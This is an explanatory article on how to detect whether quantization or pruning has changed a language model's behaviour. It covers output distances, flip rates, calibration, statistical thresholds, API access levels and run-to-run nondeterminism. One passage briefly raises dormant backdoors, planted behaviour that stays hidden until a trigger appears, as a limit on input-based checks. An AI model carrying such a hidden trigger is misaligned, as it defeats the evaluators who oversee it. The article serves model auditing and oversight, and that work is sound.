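# Detecting behaviour changes in compressed AI models from output distributions, confidence calibration and accuracy

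## What does compression change, and how could anyone notice?

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller or cheaper to run, usually by storing its numbers less precisely or by deleting some of them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of these numbers, called weights, and uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Compression alters the weights, so it also alters the predictions. Users often wouldn't notice the difference, but sometimes the compressed model gives different answers, stops refusing dangerous requests or produces useless text. Detecting such a change means comparing the compressed model with the original, or reference, model and deciding whether their outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

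### From scores to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The full list of probabilities is the model's output distribution. The software draws one token from it, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

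Suppose a model is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens matter, Canberra with a logit of 5, Sydney with 4 and Melbourne with 3. At a temperature of $T = 1$, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model's confidence is the probability of its top answer, 0.665. Its margin is the gap between the top answer and the runner-up, which is 0.420 in probability. In log-probability the margin is exactly 1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms), the same as the gap between the two logits, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of Canberra to 0.87. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

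If compression lowers Canberra's logit by 0.3 and raises Sydney's by 0.3, confidence drops to 0.54, but the answer is still Canberra. If the two shifts are 0.6 each, Sydney overtakes and the answer flips. In general, if no score moves by more than ε, a top answer that leads by at least 2ε cannot lose its place. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses this condition for models that rank search results. Answers with thin margins are therefore the ones at risk. Even these flip only if compression narrows the margin, and Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that it narrowed small margins about as often as it widened them.

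### Rounding, deleting and other ways to shrink a model

The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers in fewer bits. Labs usually release weights at 16 bits each, according to Red Hat's *llm quantization guide how to do it and how it helps* (2026). A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and would take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

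Compression software can store weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest point on a grid. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. For a block of weights whose largest value is 0.70, the grid points are 0.10 apart in this example, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.40, an error of 0.03. With 8 bits, the steps shrink to about 0.0055 and the error to 0.0007. With 2 bits, a simple symmetric grid contains only −0.70, 0 and 0.70, so 0.37 becomes 0.70. The compressed file stores each weight's grid position as a small integer, plus one scale per block to convert the integers back to weights.

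The choice of scale matters a good deal. Some methods first run a sample of text, called the fitting text, through the model to find which weights affect its output most, then choose scales that protect those weights. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, quantized a small coding model with and without this step, keeping the original weights, the software and the mix of number formats the same. At three levels of quantization, the version made without fitting text solved none of 164 programming problems, while the version made with it solved between 76 and 113.

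A model file's label doesn't reliably show how far the model was compressed. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the model files directly and found that two builds labelled "3-bit" stored 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight, because some parts of the network stay at higher precision. One "2-bit" build mixed eight number formats and averaged 2.79 bits per weight.

Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. *Enhancing Large Multimodal Models with Adaptive Sparsity and KV Cache Compression* (2025) describes one rule, which ranks each weight by its absolute value times the size of the inputs it multiplies. Layer removal is cruder and deletes whole processing stages of the network. Compression of the attention cache leaves the weights unchanged and shrinks the intermediate results the model stores for text it has already processed. These methods work differently, but they all change the logits,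 so Felicio could study them with the same measurements.

Together AI, a company that hosts models, notes that developers now train open models such as DeepSeek-V4 in 8-bit and 4-bit formats from the start. Such models may have no 16-bit original to compare them with.

### The model in the audit and the model in use

According to Red Hat, almost every language model in production runs quantized. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an article for a policy audience, Ferrara (2026) points out that the evaluations released with a model usually describe the full-precision version, so people often download a build that nobody tested. Ferrara argues that this matters for regulation because regimes such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on documented evaluations, and an evaluation is valid only for the artifact it was run on. Ferrara's modest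 remedy is to record the precision and configuration of whatever the evaluator tested.

Patodiya tested all 305 eligible code-capable files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, on 164 programming problems. Seven solved six or fewer. All seven were low-bit versions of models with four billion weights or fewer. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and each rebuild matched the published file exactly. These files were not corrupt, so checking that the download arrived intact would not have flagged them.

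It is easy to notice when a compressed model fails outright, but harder to notice when it still writes well and has lost something else. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, scores for text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The models were small, with at most about seven billion weights, and other language models did the grading. Ferrara's larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, seem more robust. Down to 4.0 measured bits, the share of answers that challenged or declined a stereotype stayed within 5 points of its level at full precision, but at 2.8 bits and below it fell by 25 to 54 points.

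Differences in compression method help reconcile these results. Seven of Kadadekar's nine bad cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that Ferrara did not test. In the file format used for Ferrara's conventional builds, Kadadekar's main 4-bit setting changed refusals by less than 3 points. Bit count alone therefore predicts rather little about how a compressed model will behave.

Someone who uses a model over the internet has even less information, because the provider can change what runs behind its API (the interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer) without notice. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. Those bugs did not involve compression, but they give some idea of how long a change can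 go unnoticed. Developers of open models have a related worry because other companies serve their models. The developer of the Kimi models, which wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that releasing a model is "only half the battle", published a tool for checking those companies.

### What the person checking can see

Changes are easiest to detect for someone who has both models. A developer who has just quantized a model can run the original and the quantized copy side by side and read every probability from each. Researchers call this white-box access.

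Grey-box access means that an API returns some probabilities along with its text, normally as logarithms and only for the few most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, between 5 and 20 per token. Access to the newest commercial models seems to be narrower. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. APIs that do return probabilities may give them only for text that their own model wrote. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in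 LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some closed APIs could not score text chosen by the checker.

With black-box access the checker sees only text, but can still test for changes in two ways. If the advertised model has public weights, the checker can run a trusted copy and compute how probable the returned text is under it, as *API-TAIL* (2026) does. The checker can also look for prompts where the top two tokens are tied, with no margin between them. At a temperature near zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny shift in the logits is enough to make it settle on one. The checker can request a single token repeatedly and watch for the alternation to stop. Chauvin and colleagues built their 2026 test on this effect.

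### Putting the same question to both models

A paired comparison sends identical inputs through the reference model and the compressed model and records the difference for each input. If the models received different questions, any gap in the results might come from the questions rather than the compression.

Long answers are also hard to compare because once the two models choose different tokens, each continues from its own text, so they are in effect answering different prompts. Teacher forcing avoids this problem. The checker fixes a text in advance and has both models score it token by token. At the fifth token, for instance, both models are given the same first four, and each outputs its probabilities for the fifth. Felicio used this design to compare 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. In most of the tests, the fixed text was one the original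 model had generated by greedy decoding.

Teacher forcing counts the positions at which the models would choose different tokens, but it doesn't show how one early difference would affect the rest of a freely generated answer.

Paired comparisons may stop after deployment, because only the compressed model runs. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* offers a partial solution for search models. The operator runs both models once on a batch of unlabelled inputs and measures how much compression changes the score gaps between the compressed model's top result and the other results. The operator uses these measurements to set a minimum margin, and later trusts the compressed model's top result only when its margin reaches that minimum.

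A checker can compute three kinds of statistics from a paired record. The first measures the distance between the two output distributions, for example by total variation or KL divergence. The second measures whether the compressed model's confidence still matches how often it is right, commonly through the expected calibration error. The third, which is the oldest and simplest, compares accuracy on a reference set, a fixed list of questions with known answers. All three depend on the inputs the checker chooses, which is a serious problem when the model has a dormant backdoor, planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

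### Alarms, misses and thresholds

Whichever statistic the checker picks, it will rarely be exactly zero, even for a model that nobody has touched. The checker therefore sets a threshold and reports a change when the statistic exceeds it. Imagine trying such a test on 100 unchanged models and 100 changed ones, with these invented results:

| | Test reports a change | Test reports no change |
|---|---|---|
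| 100 unchanged models | 5 | 95 |
| 100 changed models | 80 | 20 |

The test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, so its power, the share of real changes it catches, is 80%. A report needs to give both error rates, because a test that never reports a change has no false alarms but misses every real change.

The significance level is the false-alarm rate that the checker chooses to tolerate before looking at the data. Many tests compare it with a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. In their 2025 work on log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues compute the p-value by pooling the measurements from both models, splitting the pool at random into two groups many times, and counting how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of splits do, a test at the 5% level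 reports a change.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Researchers use the ROC AUC to judge a statistic without choosing a single threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots power against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC can make a test look better than it is in practice because it averages over thresholds that no one would use.

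The table also has equal numbers of changed and unchanged models, which is not true of real monitoring. If only 10 models in 1,000 had changed, the same test would detect 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms. If it ran every hour on a single unchanged endpoint, it would raise about 36 false alarms a month.

Papers also differ on what counts as "unchanged". *API-TAIL* counts a provider that serves the advertised model at 8 bits as honest, so an alarm there is an error. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues aimed to detect any systematic difference in the output, including one caused by new hardware, so they would count an alarm over the same switch to 8 bits as a success.

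## How is the distance between two models' outputs measured?

When the reference model and the compressed model read the same text, each produces a list of probabilities at every token. A distance measure reduces each pair of lists to one number, and the checker averages that number over the text. Reports on compressed models usually give KL divergence, which works well for comparing compressed copies of one model on one text but is a poor guide to how many answers changed across different models or texts.

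### Four measures and two small examples

Let $p_i$ be the reference model's probability for token $i$, and $q_i$ the compressed model's. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance between two models' outputs is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's distribution over tokens into the other's (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026, *Accuracy is Not Enough*). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no token gets probability from both models.

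KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, works with ratios instead of differences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each token's ratio is weighted by the reference model's probability for that token. Swapping the order of the two models usually gives a different number. Felicio puts the reference model first, as do Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) in *Displacement Is Not Direction*.

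Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the question of order by comparing each model with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It never exceeds 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1.

The flip rate ignores the probabilities and counts how often the top token differs. Over $T$ positions in a text,

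$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max q_t\right]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the two top tokens differ and 0 if they agree.

Here are two invented positions with three possible tokens each. The top two tokens are almost equally likely in one position, while a single token is much more likely than the rest in the other.

| | Close race | Clear favourite |
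|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Compressed model | 0.43, 0.47, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.15, 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0027 | 0.0061 |
| Top answer | flips | stays |

In both cases 0.07 of probability moves from the top token to the runner-up, so total variation is the same. For the close race, KL is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.43) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.47), or 0.0754 − 0.0645 = 0.0109. KL is twice as large for the clear favourite because the runner-up's probability nearly doubles there, from 0.08 to 0.15, but grows by only 18% in the close race. The top token changes only in the close race, so a checker who looked for changed answers where KL was highest would pick the wrong position.

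KL also has no upper limit. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.01, the compressed model gives it one in ten billion, and both models put the remaining probability on one other token. Total variation is 0.01, but KL is 0.17 nats, more than seven times its value in the example with a clear favourite. A few such cases can dominate an average of KL.

Some papers use the word "flip" more narrowly. Nikolić and colleagues trace the term to Dutta and colleagues (2024), who counted only answers that changed between right and wrong, so replacing one wrong answer with another isn't a flip. Qamar and colleagues also count right-wrong changes, and one of their results shows that this count can differ widely from a distance over the whole vocabulary. A 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B, answering questions about everyday physics, had a total variation of 0.56 at the end of the prompt, but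 only 4.84% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Much of the probability could have moved between tokens that made no difference to the choice of answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, because gains and losses inside a group cancel.

None of the four measures shows whether the compressed model's new answer is better or worse than the original's, so two compressed models can be equally far from the original but cause different amounts of harm.

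### The chance that both models produce the same token

One minus total variation has a more intuitive reading. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, call its average over a text the expected acceptance rate:

$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_i \min(p_{t,i},\, q_{t,i}) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

For each token, the models share the smaller of their two probabilities. In the close race, the shared parts are 0.43, 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 0.93. A single random draw can decide both models' outputs. With probability 0.93, it lands in the shared part and both models produce the same token. Otherwise, the reference model produces its most likely token and the compressed model produces the token that the reference model ranks second. This arrangement, called an optimal coupling, keeps each model's token probabilities unchanged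 and makes the models agree as often as possible.

Two models agree far less often when they sample separately. In the close-race example, independent draws from the two models would match 41% of the time, and two draws from the reference model would match only 42% of the time. With greedy decoding, the models would never match in the close race and would always match when there is a clear favourite. An expected acceptance rate of 93% therefore measures shared probability and doesn't imply that 93% of the words in two transcripts will match.

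In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next token and a larger model accepts or rejects it. The probability of accepting token $i$ is $\min(1, p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the larger and small models assign to it. Averaged over the tokens the small model drafts, the chance of acceptance is exactly one minus the total variation between the two models' distributions.

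Helcig and colleagues call a compressed model "distribution-lossless" if its expected acceptance rate is at least 99%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional 4-bit copy reached 93.8%, and a copy that averaged 5.59 bits per weight, with more bits for sensitive layers, reached 99.4%. Long answers can still differ at 99%, since if each token independently had a 99% chance of matching, a 100-token answer would match in full only 37% of the time.

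### How many answers does a given distance change?

To find out how distance converts into flips, Felicio altered 19 models with between 1 and 72 billion weights in nine ways. The alterations were plain rounding, two quantization methods that use fitting text (GPTQ and AWQ), three kinds of pruning, quantization of the attention cache, layer removal, and random noise added to the weights. The altered copies scored text from five collections: school mathematics, exam questions, Wikipedia continuations written by the models, the real Wikipedia continuations, and a mixture of mathematics and exam questions, with the exam half in Portuguese. The 802 measurements were unevenly distributed, with 45% coming from the mixture and only 24 measurements from layer removal.

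The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If average total variation is 0.03, roughly 3% of the top tokens have probably changed. The rule uses no fitted constant, so someone can apply it to a published figure without running either model. It holds only for averages over many positions, because at any single position the top token either changes or doesn't, as in the two examples above, and total variation alone doesn't determine which.

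There is no obvious reason for the ratio to be near one, and Felicio's explanation starts from a simplified case. Suppose only two tokens compete, with a margin of $g$ nats in log-probability, and compression changes the margin by a small amount $\Delta g$. The probability that moves is about $\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,|\Delta g|$, where $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ is the top token's probability. A nearly tied pair moves by a quarter of $|\Delta g|$, and a pair 3 nats apart by less than a twentieth. If margins are spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of positions per nat, the averages are

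$$\mathrm{TV} \approx \rho\,|\Delta g| \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg = \frac{\rho\,|\Delta g|}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho\,|\Delta g|}{2}$$

Only about half of the shifts narrow the margin, which halves the flip rate. For example, if margins are spread evenly from 0 to 10 nats and compression shifts each by 0.2 nats, 2% of positions have margins below 0.2 nats. Half of those margins narrow, so 1% of positions flip. Average total variation is also 0.01.

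Neither simplification holds for real text. Margins are concentrated near zero, which produces more flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips. These two effects largely offset each other across Felicio's models and texts, so the ratio is close to one partly by chance. The ratio could be further from one for a model whose margins are distributed differently.

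### Why KL grows with the square of the change

KL needs a conversion before it says anything about flips. Its smallest possible value is zero, which it takes when the two models agree exactly, and near a minimum a smooth function is flat. Small changes therefore affect KL only through their squares. If compression changes the logits by $\Delta z$, then to a good approximation

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

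where the variance weights each token by its probability in the reference model. Doubling every logit change quadruples the variance. The log-probability margin between the top two tokens changes by $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2$, which merely doubles. Flips depend on the margin, so they grow roughly as the square root of KL.

In the Canberra example from the previous section, lowering Canberra's logit by 0.1 and raising Sydney's by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.0038 and a total variation of 0.040. Doubling both shifts to 0.2 roughly quadruples KL, to 0.0154, and roughly doubles total variation, to 0.082.

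In Felicio's measurements, the square-root rule held well up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covered 8-bit to 5-bit rounding and most 4-bit copies. The best-fitting power averaged 0.53 on school mathematics and 0.48 on real Wikipedia text, rather than exactly 0.5. The rule broke down at 2 bits because nearly every top token had already changed while KL kept rising, to between 8 and 18 nats.

As a result, an improvement looks bigger in KL than in changed answers. Some versions of Google's Gemma-3 models went through extra training to prepare them for 4-bit storage. This training cut KL to 29–57% of its value under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but it cut the number of changed answers only to 55–77%.

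### The same KL on different text

To convert KL into flips (changes in the top token), the checker must also multiply the square root of the KL by a factor. Felicio found that this factor was nearly the same for all nine kinds of alteration within any one model and text, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A reported KL of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens changed.

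Most of this spread comes from the order of two operations. A report averages KL over the tokens, and the reader then takes the square root of the average, whereas flips follow the square root at each token. Suppose that in one text every token has a KL of 0.01, and in another text one token in ten has a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01. The square root is 0.1 at every token of the first text, but in the second it averages only 0.032, so the second text should have about a third as many flips. Felicio writes the conversion factor as a product:

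$$\frac{\text{flip rate}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}} = \frac{\text{flip rate}}{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}} \cdot J, \qquad J = \frac{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\mathrm{KL}_t}}$$

The factor $J$ equals 1 when all tokens have the same KL, and falls as the divergence becomes concentrated on fewer tokens. It was 0.38 on school mathematics, where a model predicts most tokens with near certainty and a few account for the change, and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. Differences in $J$ accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor.

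Total variation avoids the problem because it grows in proportion to the change at each token. Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded but still has the problem, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change, as KL does. The conversion factor varied 3.6-fold between models and texts for Jensen-Shannon, 4.0-fold for KL and 1.33-fold for total variation.

KL is risky for comparing figures from separate reports. Felicio took every pair of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with more flips also had the larger distance. Within one model and one text, KL misordered 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL misordered 10.8% and total variation misordered 1.3%. Helcig and colleagues report a pair that fits this pattern. At 4 bits, the quantization method QTIP gave a KL of 0.017 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.024 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the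 larger model seems to have moved much further from its original. But the models' expected acceptance rates were 95.2% and 95.4% respectively, which puts the larger model very slightly closer to its original.

### What a flip requires of the margin

The ratio of 1.05 is an observation. Felicio also proves a bound that holds for any change whatever. Let $\delta$ be the reference model's margin in probability. If the top token changes, then

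$$\mathrm{TV} \geq \frac{\delta}{2}$$

Another token can overtake the most likely one only if the probability the top token loses and the probability the other token gains add up to at least the margin between them. Total variation equals the sum of all losses across the vocabulary, and also the sum of all gains, so neither change can exceed it. The top token can therefore change only if total variation is at least half the margin. In the example with a margin of 0.10, that means at least 0.05, and the actual value is 0.07. In the example with a margin of 0.82, total variation would have to reach at least 0.41.

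Over a whole text, for any margin $h$ that the checker chooses, the bound becomes

$$\text{flip rate} \leq F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a margin below $h$. Low-margin positions might all flip, and the rest can flip only if total variation there is at least $h/2$, which can't happen often when the average is small.

The bound is reliable, but it allows far more changes than usually occur. Suppose 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and average total variation is 0.01. The bound then allows 20% of top tokens to change, although probably only about 1% did. The inequality held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked, and a typical copy's flip rate was only 16% of what the bound allowed. The bound can serve as a guarantee, but it doesn't explain why ordinary compression changes so few answers.

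### Predictions that held and predictions that failed

Felicio settled most of the analysis after seeing the data, which makes a neat ratio less convincing. Two later tests were stricter, because the predictions were on file before the new data existed. The first used eight models from the main study on a new kind of text, Python programs. The second used three new models on four kinds of text, and included copies that ran on real quantization software. (The main study had simulated compression.)

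| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Python programs, eight familiar models** | |
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 models |
| Median flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| Total variation keeps a fixed ratio to the per-token square root of KL | 4 of 8 |
| $J$ predicts the KL conversion factor to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
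| **Three new models, four kinds of text** | |
| Flips grow as KL to a power in the same range | 12 of 12 model-text pairs |
| Median flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.99 and 1.25 | 10 of 12 |
| At least 90% of copies have a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 | 10 of 12 |
| Copies from real software or official releases have a ratio in that band | 37 of 38 copies |
| Total variation predicts flips on another text better than KL, with a median error of at most 10% | 2 of 3 models |

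The predictions about converting KL into flips mostly failed on the Python programs, where some kinds of alteration deviated from the shared curve by as much as 43%. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than most other methods did, so KL understated how many answers pruning changed. Total variation succeeded in 8 out of 8 cases on the same programs, but the permitted range was wide. The measured ratios are better evidence, since they all fell between 0.98 and 1.05.

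The failures in the second test came mainly from one model, Mistral-Nemo. Its median ratio on code was 0.91, and predictions of its flip rates on new text using total variation were off by a median of 15.6%. Predictions using KL were much worse, off by 51.8%. The test supports no conclusion about 8-bit floating-point formats, which are common in practice, because 10 of the 12 runs using them produced invalid logits and were excluded.

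Evidence from other studies is more limited and less clear. Helcig and colleagues found that a copy of Qwen3-8B with an expected acceptance rate of 99% chose a different top token at 1.9% of positions, nearly twice what the ratio would predict. However, they measured the two figures on different texts, and the top-token changes came from only 15 prompts.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, ran a more direct test on Laya, a small model that reads a question with several options and gives each option a probability. On questions like those in its training data, rounding the weights caused 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's figure. On public exam questions unlike its training data, they had predicted fewer than 0.6 flips per unit, but the median was 1.75. Laya does little better than chance on these questions, so the probabilities it gives the options are probably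 close together, and a small shift can then change many answers. Total variation also did not track flips when they deleted layers. This matters for Felicio's result too, because layer removal was the least common of the nine alterations and fell furthest from the shared KL curve.

The rule is therefore best supported for quantized language models reading ordinary text. Felicio expects it to hold where an alteration moves the logits much as random noise would, and warns against assuming the same of fine-tuning. If both models are available, no conversion is needed, because flips can be counted in the same run used to compute a distance.

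### Where the numbers go wrong

A vocabulary can exceed 150,000 tokens, so many programs keep only the most probable ones, and the result depends on how they handle the rest. Felicio kept the reference model's top 64 tokens and merged all the others into one extra token. Merging tokens can reduce the distance but never increase it, and here the reduction was usually very small. The full vocabulary gave a median KL 0.3% higher and total variation 0.1% higher, although for one copy in twenty the gaps were at least 11% and 7%.

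Dropping the remaining tokens is riskier. Suppose the top ten tokens hold 97% of the probability. A program that calculates total variation as one minus the shared probability will then report a distance of 0.03 between a model and itself, unless it rescales the probabilities. If each model's own top ten is used, a token on the reference model's list may also be missing from the compressed model's list. Its probability there is then treated as zero, which makes KL infinite. Anyone using an API that returns only 5 to 20 log-probabilities will run into this.

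Repetitive text also distorts the conversion from KL to flips. When Felicio asked chat models to continue raw text with greedy decoding, many fell into loops, and the conversion factor dropped about tenfold. Felicio had to discard those texts. Dividing both models' logits by the same temperature changes all the distances but none of the flips, so the temperature needs to be reported with the distance.

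Ties between the top logits cause false flips. Many models compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can only represent numbers 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.05 and 19.98 both become 20. A tiny numerical difference can then change the greedy choice, even if the model hasn't changed. In Felicio's data, a median of 1.16% of greedy choices were exact ties, and the figure was 6.21% for one model and text. Ties produced most of the flips among the mildest alterations. Computing the final layer in 32-bit numbers fixes this problem.

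The code that calculates KL can also introduce errors. In theory KL is never negative, but users of PyTorch, the most common software library for neural networks, have reported negative values since 2019. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, traced them to rounding. In the close race, KL was the small difference between two larger numbers, 0.0754 and 0.0645. If only 0.0007 of probability had moved instead of 0.07, the two numbers would be 0.0007005 and 0.0006994, and KL would be 0.0000011. The standard 16-bit format stores numbers just below 0.5 in steps of 0.00024, so rounding one probability can introduce an error about a hundred times larger than KL itself.

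The problem is worst for the compressed models that are closest to their originals. Yang and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies over 16,384 tokens. PyTorch's usual function understated the average KL by 19% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and gave negative values at 30% and 12% of tokens, respectively. Another PyTorch routine returned infinity at nearly every token because many probabilities were too small for the number format and had become zero. A third setting averaged over the whole vocabulary as well as the text, and showed no difference between the copies and the original.

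PyTorch users who report negative KL values are usually advised to replace them with zero, but this leaves the wrong values that happen to be positive. Fixing the function alone doesn't help either. When Yang and colleagues gave it exact arithmetic, the result was still off by at least 1% at more than 96% of the tokens, because the probabilities had lost precision before the function received them. They instead compute KL directly from the two models' logits, using a formula in which every term is zero or positive. This method matched a 64-bit calculation on all of the same tokens.

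## How much do the statistics move when the model has not changed?

The same model can give different probabilities, and sometimes different answers, when it runs twice on the same question, so part of the difference between a reference model and a compressed copy may not come from compression. The noise floor of a statistic is how much it moves when the weights stay the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured it for two models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. Restarts, larger batches and software changes altered between 0 and 0.92% of the answers, while 8-bit quantization altered 0.88 to 2.12% and 4-bit quantization altered 3.50 to 5.79%. On this evidence, a checker can easily tell 4-bit compression from noise, but whether they can detect 8-bit compression depends on how they run the models.

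### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A language model computes its logits through a long series of such sums, many with thousands of terms.

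Horace He argues in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that an unchanged model's answers vary because of the load on the server, not because a GPU's parallel cores may finish in a different order each time, as people often assume. Repeating one matrix multiplication on one GPU gives exactly the same bits every time. But a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its kernels (the small GPU programs that carry out each operation) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one prompt depends on how busy the server is.

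Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The serving engine, the program that runs the model and handles requests, can also change the arithmetic by cutting a long prompt into pieces, drafting several tokens at once, or reusing stored results for text it has already processed (*Vosti*, 2026). Reuse caused most of the differences between repeated runs in Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). With this reuse, called caching, turned on, between 8.8% and 77.5% of multi-step tasks took a different course when repeated, depending on the configuration. For one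 4-bit model, switching off a cache in the engine llama.cpp made 79 of 80 tasks repeat exactly. The exception was the first task, which had started from an empty cache in one run but not in the other.

Engines also contain several kernels for the same job. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran an 8-bit model with 1.7 billion weights in the engine vLLM and changed only one kernel. Each kernel reproduced its own text exactly after a restart on all eight prompts tested, but the two kernels produced different text in all 64 longer comparisons. Both kernels multiply and add 8-bit integers, which is exact in any order, so Chen traced the difference to the next step, where the kernel converts the integers back to floating-point numbers. Given identical inputs, the two kernels' outputs differed by at most one rounding step in any layer, but this changed the top token at 4.7% of 16,384 positions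 under teacher forcing, mostly where the margin was small.

Comparing logged answers with later scores can be misleading even if the model has not changed. In Chen's data, when the same kernel scored a finished text in one pass, its top token differed from the token it had originally generated at 8.6% of positions.

### Text, labels and probabilities have different floors

Long answers are the noisiest outputs to compare, because each token is another chance for a near-tie to flip, and a flip can change everything after it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which eight senders queried one Gemma 4 31B server at the same time. The full text varied on 58 of 70 prompts, but the label the model assigned varied on only 5.

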